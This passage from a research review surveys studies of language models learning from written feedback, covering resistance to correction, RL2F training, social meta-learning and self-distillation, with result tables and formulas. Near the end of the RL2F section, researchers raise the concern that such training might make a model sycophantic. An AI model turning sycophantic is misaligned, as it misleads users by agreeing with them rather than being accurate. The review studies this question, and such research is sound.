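Jiang and colleagues reversed this conclusion in the version published at NeurIPS in 2025. Using a different measure of confidence, semantic entropy, they found that models did resist correction of high-confidence answers. To calculate semantic entropy, a researcher samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Ten samples that all give 1/4 have an entropy of 0, while an even split between 1/4 and 1/2 gives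 about 0.69. The two measures may disagree because token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, which can be high even when the answer itself is firmly fixed.

A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample will give it again in the next round unless the comment has a strong effect. Low entropy indicates how strong that effect must be, but it doesn't explain why accurate comments so often fail to change the model's answer.

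Other explanations had less support. Jiang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how familiar Llama 3.3 was with the people and things in PopQA's questions, and found no consistent relationship between familiarity and accuracy over successive rounds. Longer calculations did not make a model more resistant either. Llama 4 Scout initially scored 2.2 percent on five-digit multiplication and 0.9 percent on six-digit multiplication, but it improved more on the six-digit problems.

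A model may also describe a correction accurately without applying it. One problem asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is 1/2, because the centre and a corner of the rectangle sit diagonally opposite each other in each quarter, so half of the quarter's area is nearer the centre. Llama 4 Scout assumed that the points near the centre form a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4. A comment on this answer explained that the boundary usually runs at an angle. When the researchers asked Scout whether its understanding had changed, it said yes and restated the point about the angled boundary. In its next attempt it described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

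Jiang and colleagues say they have no definite explanation for this resistance. They suspect that understanding the comment, following instructions and revising beliefs all interact, and suggest investigating this by intervening on a model's internal computations. The prompt may also contribute. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, and after five rounds the prompt can contain five copies of the same wrong answer. Because the experiment always kept the full history, it cannot show whether deleting the old answers, or replacing them with a short list of rejected ones, would help.

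### Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 with a teacher

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested somewhat newer models. The students were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5, all without additional training. They worked on four difficult sets of tasks: HardMath2 (graduate-level applied mathematics), ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), Codeforces (competitive programming) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning problems).

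As in the earlier experiment, a teacher with privileged information commented on each wrong answer and the student tried again. Two automatic checks flagged the teacher's comments for revealing the solution in only 0.3 percent of cases on average. All four models left many problems unsolved after several rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, solved about 20 percent of the ARC-AGI puzzles and a third of the Codeforces problems with a teacher's help.

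Larger Gemini models tended to do better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. On HardMath2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro began with almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5 improved more over the following rounds. This suggests that the ability to use feedback is partly separate from the ability to solve a problem unaided. GPT-5 may also have had a better teacher, since the method allows a copy of the student to write the comments.

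Klissarov and colleagues did not estimate a target accuracy or include a condition in which students heard only that they were wrong, so the low scores could reflect either resistance to correction or the difficulty of the task. The argument that models disregard feedback depends more on the published conversations than on these scores.

In one example, a HardMath2 question asks how the solution of a differential equation behaves far from the origin. The expected answer approaches 1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered −1/(x − t), which approaches 0. The teacher pointed out the likely mistake, which was assuming that the solution becomes small. Flash considered the objection, wrote "I think I should stick with my answer" and repeated the answer. After a second, more detailed comment, it gave the same answer with no reasoning.

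The first repetition is a good example of resistance. The second is less clear, because this time the teacher asked for a correction term to add to −1/(x − t). Adding one would not have changed the leading part of the answer, which was all the question required.

In another conversation, Flash seems to have been right. The task was to find an approximation that holds across a whole interval when a parameter ε is very small. Flash's formula and the accepted one join the same pieces in slightly different ways, and the difference disappears as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01 they never differ by more than 0.05, on a curve that rises from 1 to about 3.2. Both are valid answers, but the checker rejected Flash's version and the teacher then criticised it. Flash repeated its answer twice, which counts against it in the experiment. Automatic checking can therefore exaggerate resistance on tasks where a correct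 answer has more than one form.

Klissarov and colleagues propose that the models lack "in-context plasticity". In research on training, plasticity means a neural network's ability to change its predictions in response to new information, which some networks lose as training continues. Klissarov and colleagues use the term to describe how models respond to text in the prompt, but they don't identify a cause inside the model. They did reduce the problem with further training, so the limitation is not permanent.

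A model can also seem to resist correction when it misinterprets which task the comment applies to. In an example from the same study, a user tells two commercial models to "be concise" after a long explanation. One shortens the explanation, treating the comment as a request for repair. The other leaves the explanation as it is and says it will keep its replies short from now on, treating the comment as a request for carry-over. The user probably wanted the explanation shortened, but the second model didn't ignore the comment.

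### Evidence from ordinary feedback

The solvers in both studies were at least a year old by late 2026. Repeating the experiments on current models would require harder questions, because a model that is right the first time never receives a comment. Many more multiple-choice questions would also help, because repeated answers are easy to count without using another model as a judge.

Models do better in more recent results. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how often a model fixes a flawed answer with and without a user's comment. The test used 2,000 synthetic cases, made by corrupting answers in four ways, and 1,000 naturalistic ones. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the revised answer resolved the issue.

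| Cases | Model | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Larger | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Synthetic | Smaller | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Naturalistic | Larger | 70 | 89 |
| Naturalistic | Smaller | 26 | 53 |

The smaller model gained more points, but it also failed more often to begin with. In the naturalistic cases, the larger model failed 30 percent of the time without user comments, and the comments removed nearly two thirds of these failures. They removed little more than a third of the smaller model's failures. Even after a user had pointed out the issue, the smaller model left it unresolved in almost half of the cases.

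These cases are probably easier to fix than those of Jiang and colleagues, whose teacher had to withhold the answer. A user who complains that a reply is too long or leaves something out has often already said what to change. *FB-Bench* (2025) tests models on 591 conversations covering eight types of task, five types of flaw and nine types of feedback, and the models' success depends on all three. A model's failure rate on competition mathematics therefore does not reliably predict how often it will ignore a request to fix a summary.

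## The view that taking feedback is a skill to be trained

Developers usually train a language model to answer a question in one go, so it gets little practice at revising an answer after criticism. On this view, that lack of practice explains why models leave so much feedback unused, and training them to respond to correction can fix it. The main evidence comes from two studies that Google DeepMind researchers released in February 2026. In both, the researchers turned ordinary problems into conversations with a teacher and rewarded the model for eventually reaching the right answer. The aim is to make a model better at using feedback in general, including on subjects outside its training.

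### What training on single answers does

In reinforcement learning for mathematics or programming, a model typically makes one attempt at a problem and a program checks the result. The model receives no written feedback, so the training cannot reward it for using any.

Single-answer RL can even make a model worse at revising. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the share of new answers models gave over several attempts at a problem. After single-answer RL, that share fell in every model they examined, from 78.0 to 65.7 percent in a model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0 to 15.4 percent in one with 1.5 billion. When a model they had trained themselves failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70 percent of cases.

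Liu and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. If a model ignores its earlier attempts and gives answer y with probability q(y), the chance that two attempts match is the sum of q(y)² over all answers. If one answer has a probability of 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, two attempts match 27.5 percent of the time. If training raises the most likely answer to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, two attempts match about 81 percent of the time. RL concentrates probability in this way, which is useful when the most likely answer is right. When that answer is wrong, the model needs to respond to the conversation to stop repeating it.

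If using feedback were simply a by-product of general ability, the models that solve most problems unaided should also gain most from comments. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, tested this with 13 open models of 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model acted as student and as teacher, on mathematics, programming, language puzzles and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. For each student they calculated

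(accuracy after 10 attempts − accuracy after 1) / (1 − accuracy after 1),

which is the share of initially unsolved problems that the student went on to solve. Students with similar first-attempt accuracy differed widely on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained far more and finished ahead.

The choice of student explained between 77.1 and 96.5 percent of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher between 1.3 and 12.4 percent. This suggests that the student usually limits the gains. The wide range of model sizes probably exaggerates the difference, since a model with one billion parameters will fail at olympiad mathematics whoever teaches it. Cupiał and colleagues did not train any of the models, so their results support the idea that taking feedback is a separate skill but do not show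 that training improves it.

### How RL2F works

Klissarov and colleagues, who tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 with a teacher, also developed a training method called Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback (RL2F). It needs problems whose answers a program can check, and proceeds as follows:

1. The student model reads a problem and gives an answer.
2. A program checks the answer. If it is right, the conversation ends with a reward of 1.
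3. If it is wrong, a teacher model writes a comment. The teacher has privileged information, such as a reference solution or the output of hidden tests, and has instructions not to reveal the answer.
4. The student tries again, with the whole conversation in its prompt.
5. If the student is still wrong when it runs out of turns, the reward is 0.
6. RL adjusts the student's weights to make the behaviour in successful conversations more likely.

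The teacher can be a copy of the student model. It doesn't have to be better at mathematics, because it is given the solution, which makes mistakes much easier to find. A developer can therefore turn existing collections of problems into practice conversations without a stronger model or human teachers.

Two kinds of learning take place. The inner kind is ordinary in-context updating within a conversation. For example, a student model might learn from a comment that the solution to an equation doesn't shrink to zero, and use this in its next attempt.

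The outer training happens between conversations and changes the weights. Since the reward covers the whole conversation, it can strengthen any habit that helped the student get from a comment to a correct answer, such as returning to the faulty step or abandoning a failed approach. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The name RL2F alludes to RL², a method from 2016 in which a slow RL algorithm trains a network to behave like a fast one. Some meta-learning methods need complicated calculations because they update weights in both loops. RL2F avoids these calculations because a language model can already learn something from its prompt.

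The student never receives the reward as a number, but the teacher comments only after a wrong answer, so the student can infer from any comment that its last attempt earned no reward.

The outer training still uses only one bit of information per conversation, the kind of sparse reward that Song and colleagues criticise. Comments help by making success more common. Suppose a student solves a hard problem in 2 percent of single attempts, and the training method compares eight attempts at a time. All eight will fail about 85 percent of the time (0.98⁸), leaving no difference in reward to learn from. If comments raise the success rate to 30 percent per conversation, all eight will fail only about 6 percent of the time (0.7⁸).

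### Results for Gemma and Gemini

Klissarov and colleagues first trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that does not reason at length before answering, on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. They compared RL2F with single-answer RL and with supervised training on problems and their solutions. On 500 problems held back for testing, all three methods improved the first answer by about the same amount, but RL2F pulled further ahead of the other two with each round of comments. Since the three models were about equally good at solving problems unaided, RL2F's extra gain came from better use of the conversation.

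They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason before answering, on a private set of harder mathematics problems. On the graduate-level problems of HardMath2, RL2F brought Flash almost level with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro after several rounds with a teacher, while single-answer RL helped only slightly. Pro had no RL2F training, so it might have moved ahead again with the same practice. RL2F helped Flash even though the model already criticises and revises its own work while reasoning, which might have reduced its need for practice.

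The next test used the mathematics-trained Flash on three other subjects, again with a teacher. Linguini is a set of puzzles about unfamiliar languages. The scores are percentages.

| Task with a teacher | Original Flash | Single-answer RL | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

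Single-answer RL on mathematics did not change the average, so extra mathematical training alone can't explain the improvement. However, about two thirds of the improvement comes from Linguini. The gain on the other two tasks averages 3.4 points, and Klissarov and colleagues give no margins of error.

They also tried ten tasks without a teacher, in which the model acts over several turns and sees the result of each action. Wordle, for example, marks which letters of a guess are right. In Only Connect Wall, the model sorts words into groups that share a hidden link.

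| Task without a teacher | Original Flash | Single-answer RL | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editing (Aider Polyglot) | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 |
| Maze navigation | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 |
| Only Connect Wall | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 |
| Poker | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 |
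| Twenty questions | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 |
| Word chaining | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 |
| Wordle | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 |
| Published average | 46.92 | 46.54 | 51.65 |

The published averages don't match the rows, which average 48.77, 48.34 and 53.54. The gain from RL2F is just under five points with either set of averages.

RL2F beat both other versions on seven tasks. Compared with the original model, its score fell by 2.66 points on code editing and 1 point on word chaining, though single-answer RL lowered both scores more. The maze, the word wall and circuit decoding account for more than four fifths of the total gain, and single-answer RL did even better on circuit decoding. The evidence for broad transfer is therefore strong for a few tasks and weak for the rest. Scores on movie recommendations, a task related to one of LLF-Bench's problem sets, hardly changed.

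### In-context plasticity

Klissarov and colleagues suspect that RL2F works by increasing in-context plasticity, which is how readily a model changes its answers in response to its prompt. Their main evidence is a set of conversations, including one about the differential equation on which the original Flash kept its answer. The trained Flash began with the same wrong answer, −1/(x − t). The teacher objected to the assumption that the solution tends to zero, and the model switched to a non-zero constant, (√5 − 1)/2. After a second comment it found the accepted answer, 1 + 1/√(x − t).

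The comparison is inexact because the two versions received different comments. The trained model's reasoning also refers to a hint that the solution might approach 1, so the teacher may have supplied part of the answer.

In another conversation, the trained model checked the teacher's feedback before accepting it. The teacher said that the term −2y did not belong in a simplified equation for the region near the left boundary. The model first judged the term correct. It then measured distance from the boundary on a much finer scale, found that the term became negligible, and wrote "The user was right." Its next answer matched the accepted one.

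Plasticity in this sense is not enough for learning, since a model could change its answer every time and never get closer to the truth. The second DeepMind study, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), measured the model's loss on the correct answer after each of the teacher's comments. This loss falls as the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. Averaged over the Omni-MATH test problems, it fell steadily during conversations with a trained model and showed no clear trend with the original model. The comments were therefore moving the trained model towards the right answer, even before it produced one.

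*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) defines plasticity differently, as how much an agent improves for each dollar it spends on learning. The agents had fixed weights but saved notes and tools from one game to the next. Across chess, Go and Hex, Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained about five times as much per dollar, so among these newer models, too, the best player was not the one that improved most efficiently. The ranking depended on the task, and in the adventure game NetHack, GPT-5.6 Sol got slightly worse.

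### Predicting the teacher's comments

In the basic version of RL2F, the student learns only from its own side of the conversation. Klissarov and colleagues also trained a variant to predict what the teacher would write. The teacher has the solution, but the student sees only the problem and the failed attempt, so it has to find the mistake itself to predict the comment well.

After training, the model can answer, comment on its answer as a teacher would, and try again, all without access to the solution. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to learning a world model, an internal simulation of how the environment will respond, where the environment is the teacher.

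The variant improved considerably through self-correction and did better than a model that received comments from a teacher with the solution. This is surprising because blind spots usually limit self-criticism. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that practice with an outside teacher prevents the model from cycling through its own biased comments. Another possibility is that predicting comments also made the model better at solving problems in the first place.

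Experiments by Song and colleagues, a separate team led from Carnegie Mellon University, support this second explanation. They had Llama 3.1 8B (the student) practise in two-turn conversations, with a much larger Qwen model (the teacher) commenting on its answers. One of their methods adds a penalty of −log p(c | x, y) to the usual RL objective, where p is the student's probability of the teacher's comment c on answer y to problem x. The penalty is small when the student would have written nearly the same comment. Every word of the comment contributes to the penalty, so the student can learn even from a conversation in which it never gets the right answer.

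The table shows the percentage of first answers that were right, with no comments given during the test. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 37.6 |
| Single-answer RL | 37.3 | 52.6 |
| RL over two turns with comments | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| The same, plus predicting the comments | 88.0 | 56.7 |

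Predicting the teacher's comments helped a lot on the puzzles and modestly in mathematics. It also improved self-correction, which Song and colleagues tested by letting their models criticise and revise their own answers for up to five rounds. Rewarding a model for critiques that led to better second answers did little by itself in mathematics, but also training it to predict the teacher's comments clearly improved the results. The benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

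### Social meta-learning

Psychologists use the term social meta-learning for the way children learn how to learn from other people. Cook and colleagues borrowed the term for a training method that uses the same loop as RL2F. All five also worked on RL2F, so their study usefully extends that work but does not independently check it.

Their main contribution is a comparison of supervised and online training. In the supervised version, the untrained student first had many conversations with the teacher. The researchers kept those that ended in a correct answer and trained the student to imitate its own side of them. The online version used GRPO, which generates new conversations as training goes on and compares several about the same problem. Each conversation's reward r becomes

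(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

For example, if three of eight conversations succeed, each success gets a score of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. Training makes the student's behaviour in the successful conversations more likely and in the failed ones less likely. The supervised version discards the failures.

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems. Online training improved performance on new problems much more than supervised training did. The model also kept improving for up to 10 turns in testing, although its training conversations had at most four. This matters because long practice conversations take a lot of compute. Cupiał and colleagues similarly found that the first five attempts produced between 71 and 87 percent of the improvement seen over ten.

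A four-turn conversation contains more text than a single answer, so the extra computation might explain the advantage. To test this, Cook and colleagues gave single-answer RL four times as many attempts per problem. This model did about as well on the first turn but fell steadily behind once the teacher began commenting. They also repeated their main experiments with Qwen3 8B, a model from a different developer.

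The skill also transferred between subjects. A student that had practised on mathematics made better use of comments on programming problems, where the teacher saw the results of test cases, and one that had practised on 2,000 programming problems made better use of comments on mathematics.

### Missing information and questions

People often give a model a task bit by bit instead of correcting a finished answer. A user might ask how much paint a fence needs, give its length in the next message, and only then add that it needs two coats. Cook and colleagues tested this with the Lost-in-Conversation benchmark, in which a simulated "lazy user" splits a problem into pieces and reveals one per turn until the model gives the right answer or the pieces run out. The training problems had all been stated in full from the start.

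| Training of Gemma 3 12B on mathematics | Complete problem | Revealed bit by bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Supervised, single answers | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| RL, single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Supervised, conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| RL, conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Practice in conversations raised the score on divided mathematics problems by 7.2 points, compared with 1 point for single-answer RL. The 7.2-point gain closed only about a quarter of the original 29-point gap between complete and divided problems.

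Many failures on divided problems happen because the model answers before it has all the facts. Asking a question would often work better, but the model learned to do this only slowly from practice with a teacher. Cook and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage called Q-priming, in which they generated practice conversations and replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions. The probability of a replacement on turn t was 0.75ᵗ, or 75 percent on the first turn, 56 percent on the second and 42 percent on the third. This concentrated the questions early in the conversation, when they are most useful.

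To get good questions, the researchers showed the student model its failed attempt and the teacher's private information, and told it to write a question that would help. They then trained the student on these conversations with the private information removed, and trained it further with online RL.

The finished model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask a clarifying question on Lost-in-Conversation, and made far fewer premature attempts. It also scored higher on Omni-MATH than a model whose preliminary stage contained no added questions. A fivefold increase can still mean few questions if the original model almost never asked any. Asking also has little downside in this test because the simulated user reveals another piece every turn, whereas a person might lose patience.

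### Practice with comments or practice at retrying?

RL2F rewards a correct final answer, however the student reached it. Song and colleagues point out that such a reward would work just as well if the teacher wrote meaningless text, so the student could learn to ignore the teacher and get better at retrying. Neither DeepMind study reports a comparison with students that practised over several turns without informative comments.

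In a similar approach, Liu and colleagues trained models by giving them up to five attempts at each mathematics problem and responding to wrong answers only with a phrase such as "Try again". They gave larger rewards for earlier successes and smaller rewards for repeated answers. This raised success within five attempts by up to 14 percent over single-answer RL. In Qwen2.5 3B, for example, success on mathematics problems rose from 79.7 to 88.5 percent.

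The model also improved on subjects outside its training. Its success rate on the multiple-choice test MMLU rose from 66.8 to 85.2 percent. But the model had five attempts at each question, enough to try all four options, so much of that gain could come from not repeating wrong answers. A student in RL2F may learn the same habit, which would help on any task where the first answer is often wrong.

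Informative comments do seem to help. When Song and colleagues replaced their teacher's comments during training with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the resulting models did worse on second attempts, both in mathematics and on the Knights and Knaves puzzles. The student model was small and had only two turns, so the difference may not be the same size for a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash.

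The same experiments are the closest thing to an independent replication of RL2F, because Song and colleagues also tested plain RL over two turns with a teacher's comments. This training improved second answers, as expected from RL2F. It usually did little for first answers, but on a puzzle called Binary Matrix, 95.0 percent of first answers were right after it, compared with 12.5 percent after single-answer RL. No outside group appears to have repeated the Gemini experiments, and an exact repetition would be impossible because the training problems are private.

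Other methods combine comments and RL in different ways. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains a model to give better answers without comments and, at the same time, uses a second objective to reward it for responding well when it has them. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the model comments only after it has failed, and reward it for progress that a checking program confirms.

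In three more papers, the model learns from experience instead of from a teacher. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) has the model attempt the same task over several episodes, with a record of all earlier episodes in its prompt. *MAGE* (2026) applies meta-learning to games against other agents, where the model must discover and exploit an opponent's weaknesses. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reflection to improve an attempt, but then trains the model to do without the reflection, so the aim is to store the correction itself in the model.

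### Does the student learn only one teacher's hints?

A student that practises with one teacher might learn that teacher's habits. For example, if the teacher always starts by naming the faulty step, the student could learn to look for that sentence and fail when a comment takes another form.

Cook and colleagues provide some direct evidence against this. They trained several students with teachers of different strengths, then tested them all with Gemma 3 12B as the teacher. The choice of training teacher made little difference, so students that had learned from a stronger model could also use Gemma's comments. A stronger teacher did help during the test, presumably because its comments were more informative.

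The transfer between mathematics and programming is weaker evidence on this point. The subject and the teacher's information change, but a similar model still writes the comments under similar instructions. The divided problems are a better test because the simulated user adds facts instead of criticising. The ten tasks without a teacher are better still, since the responses come from a maze or a word game. A student that had learned only to recognise one style of hint should have gained nothing on either. The students gained on both, though mostly less than with a teacher, which suggests that they learned a general readiness to revise along with some habits specific to their training.

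None of these experiments used comments from people, which are often shorter and vaguer than a teaching model's and are sometimes wrong. In both DeepMind studies the teacher knew the solution or had test results, so the student had little need to learn when not to rely on a comment. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether this training might make a model sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user.

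## The view that corrections belong in the weights

On this view, a model has learned a correction only once training has changed its weights. A comment in the prompt is lost when the conversation ends, even if RL2F has made the model better at using such comments.

Keeping corrections in the prompt can also fail within one long conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B retry hard programming problems with the feedback on its earlier attempts in the prompt. After about 840 attempts on average, the feedback no longer fitted in the prompt, and the oldest comments had to be dropped. A more immediate problem, reported by Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *vSFT*, is that agents often fail to follow written lessons in their prompts, whether or not the lessons are useful.

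Training a model on a comment is harder than training it on an example, because fine-tuning needs a target answer and RL needs a score, and a comment such as "too long" is neither. Tayal and colleagues place methods for converting comments into training signals on a "compression spectrum", from those that preserve the full critique to those that reduce it to a single number.

### Fine-tuning on revised answers

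In the oldest approach, the model uses the comment to revise its answer. Developers then remove the comment and train the model to give the revised answer directly from the request. For a request x and a revised answer y′, the loss is −log p(y′ | x), which falls as the revised answer becomes more likely.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) first tested whether models could make such revisions. Each test sentence contained up to ten offensive words, and the model had to remove up to three specified words and leave the rest. Only the largest versions of GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time.

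*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) applied the approach to summaries. The model wrote several revisions, a selection step picked the one that incorporated the most feedback, and the model was trained on it. This worked better than fine-tuning on summaries written by people. Adding comparisons, in which people choose the better of two outputs, worked better still and brought the model to human level. Written feedback and comparisons therefore seem to complement each other.

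This approach fine-tunes the model only on the revised text, so training can't distinguish the changes the comment called for from accidental ones. Li and colleagues point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that a model correcting one fact may also reorganise the answer or change its style. Fine-tuning then teaches those changes too.

Hübotter and colleagues compared a recent version of this approach with RL on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and, where available, a correct solution from another of the model's own attempts. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on successful answers it had written with this feedback raised its accuracy from 27.9 to 42.7 percent. GRPO, which used only rewards, did almost as well, reaching 41.2 percent.

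*Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024) used feedback to choose which actions an agent should imitate. GPT-4 read a description of the agent's actions and judged which ones helped with the task. For example, an agent that has to put a clean slice of lettuce in the fridge should take the lettuce to the sink but shouldn't cook it. A small feedback model learned to reproduce these judgments, and the agent trained on the actions this model marked as helpful.

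The agent doesn't directly receive GPT-4's knowledge of why lettuce belongs in the sink. It gets only a yes or no for each action, which is still more detailed than one reward for the whole attempt. The method is cheap because it needs GPT-4 only to train the feedback model. When GPT-4 produced the same number of words for either task, having it judge actions also worked better than having it name the right action. The difference was largest in ScienceWorld, a text game in which the agent can choose from many actions.

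Zhong and colleagues also tested the method in unfamiliar environments, where one round of practice guided by the feedback model raised task completion by 3.5 to 12.0 percent. The feedback model was therefore useful in new environments, but the agent still had to practise in them.

### Training on answers together with their comments

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, skip the revision. They put the comment before the question and train the model to produce the answer that received that comment. Bad answers can stay in the training data because they are paired with criticism. To get a good answer later, the user puts praise before a new question.

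In symbols, training maximises log π(o | x, c), where x is the question, o the answer and c the comment. A model that learned this perfectly would give each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o),

which is the original model's probability of the answer multiplied by the probability that the answer would receive this comment. Suppose the original model gives a good answer 10 percent of the time and a poor one 90 percent of the time, and that the teacher praises 80 percent of good answers and 10 percent of poor ones. The products are 0.08 for a good answer and 0.09 for a poor one. When the prompt contains praise, the model should therefore give a good answer about 47 percent of the time (0.08 / 0.17).

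After training on recorded answers, the model goes through an online stage in which it answers new questions with praise in the prompt, receives comments on its answers, and trains on the answers paired with those comments. If an answer prompted by praise is poor, training on it with its new comment corrects the model's association between praise and answers of that kind.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a score would have worked as well as a comment. GPT-5-nano wrote both for each answer in a single response. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5 7B.

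| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments, recorded answers only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO with scores | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The method that used comments scored only 0.3 points higher in each column than the best method without them. This lead is negligible, since changing how many updates the model made per batch of answers moved the mathematics average by 3.4 points. The method also relied partly on scores, which Luo and colleagues used to select training questions that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and to find comments that counted as praise.

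The model did learn what different comments meant. After the first stage, it solved 68.5 percent of MATH-500 problems when the prompt contained praise and 17.1 percent when it contained harsh criticism. Its answers contained code 74.3 percent of the time when the comment mentioned superfluous code and 22.7 percent of the time when the comment was plain praise.

These results also show that the user must still put the desired comment in the prompt, even though the weights store an association between kinds of comment and kinds of answer. A particular correction becomes the model's normal behaviour only if generic praise is enough to bring it out.

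The comments can be casual. In a smaller setup, remarks in the style of an ordinary user gave an average of 32.8 percent in mathematics, compared with 35.3 percent for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. In the online stage, however, praise for brevity made training unstable, because the model wrote shorter answers, received more such praise and shortened them again. Luo and colleagues solved this by removing comments about length.

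### Self-distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's predictions. Hübotter and colleagues use the same model in both roles. The student answers the question without feedback. The teacher has the feedback in its prompt and calculates how likely each part of the student's answer is given that feedback. The teacher doesn't have to write a new answer.

They call the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). For a question x, an answer y and feedback f, the loss is

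L = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t)).

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and y_<t means the tokens before position t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q), measures how far the student's predictions p are from the teacher's predictions q. Training treats the teacher as fixed, because otherwise the loss could also fall if the teacher moved towards the student and learned to ignore the feedback.

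In one of their examples, the user wants a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n." The table shows invented probabilities for the token that comes after "range(1, n". For simplicity, it treats "+ 1" as one token.

| Next token | Student, p | Teacher, q | log(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| + 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.504 |
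| Closing bracket | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.079 |

The loss at this position is 0.90 × 1.504 − 0.10 × 2.079, or about 1.15. Training lowers it by making "+ 1" less likely and the bracket more likely. If applied directly to the scores behind these two probabilities, one step of gradient descent with step size 1 would reduce the probability of "+ 1" from 0.90 to about 0.83.

The feedback is irrelevant to the function's name, so the teacher and student should assign similar probabilities to those tokens, and training should barely change them. GRPO would apply the same penalty to every token of a failed answer, including the harmless ones.

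SDPO can therefore transfer to the weights whatever part of a comment changes the model's predictions about its own answer. It takes only slightly longer than GRPO, since calculating the probabilities of existing text is much faster than generating new text. But a model that can't interpret the comment in its prompt is also a poor teacher. Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO, and within the Qwen3 family SDPO's advantage grew with model size.

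On the programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. But training and validation used the same problems, so these scores don't measure performance on new tasks, and half of the validation tests were also visible to the training program.

Two further experiments help separate the effect of the feedback from that of the more precise training signal. In the first, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's adjustments over each answer, which left one number per attempt, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback improved learning even without the more precise signal.

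The second experiment varied the feedback. The table gives the student's accuracy after 60 training steps.

| What the teacher received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9 |
| A correct solution from another attempt | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |

Using error messages alone scored no higher than GRPO's 41.2 percent, although GRPO trained for 80 steps. The large gain appeared only when the teacher also had one of the model's own correct solutions, which RL could find using rewards alone.

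SDPO can work without comments. Hübotter and colleagues tested it on science questions and tool use, giving it only successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. On new questions from the same subjects, it averaged about 70 percent, compared with about 67 percent for GRPO. It scored much higher than GRPO in chemistry but lower in biology. Some of SDPO's advantage therefore comes from adjusting individual tokens and doesn't depend on written comments.

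### Prompt or weights on one hard problem

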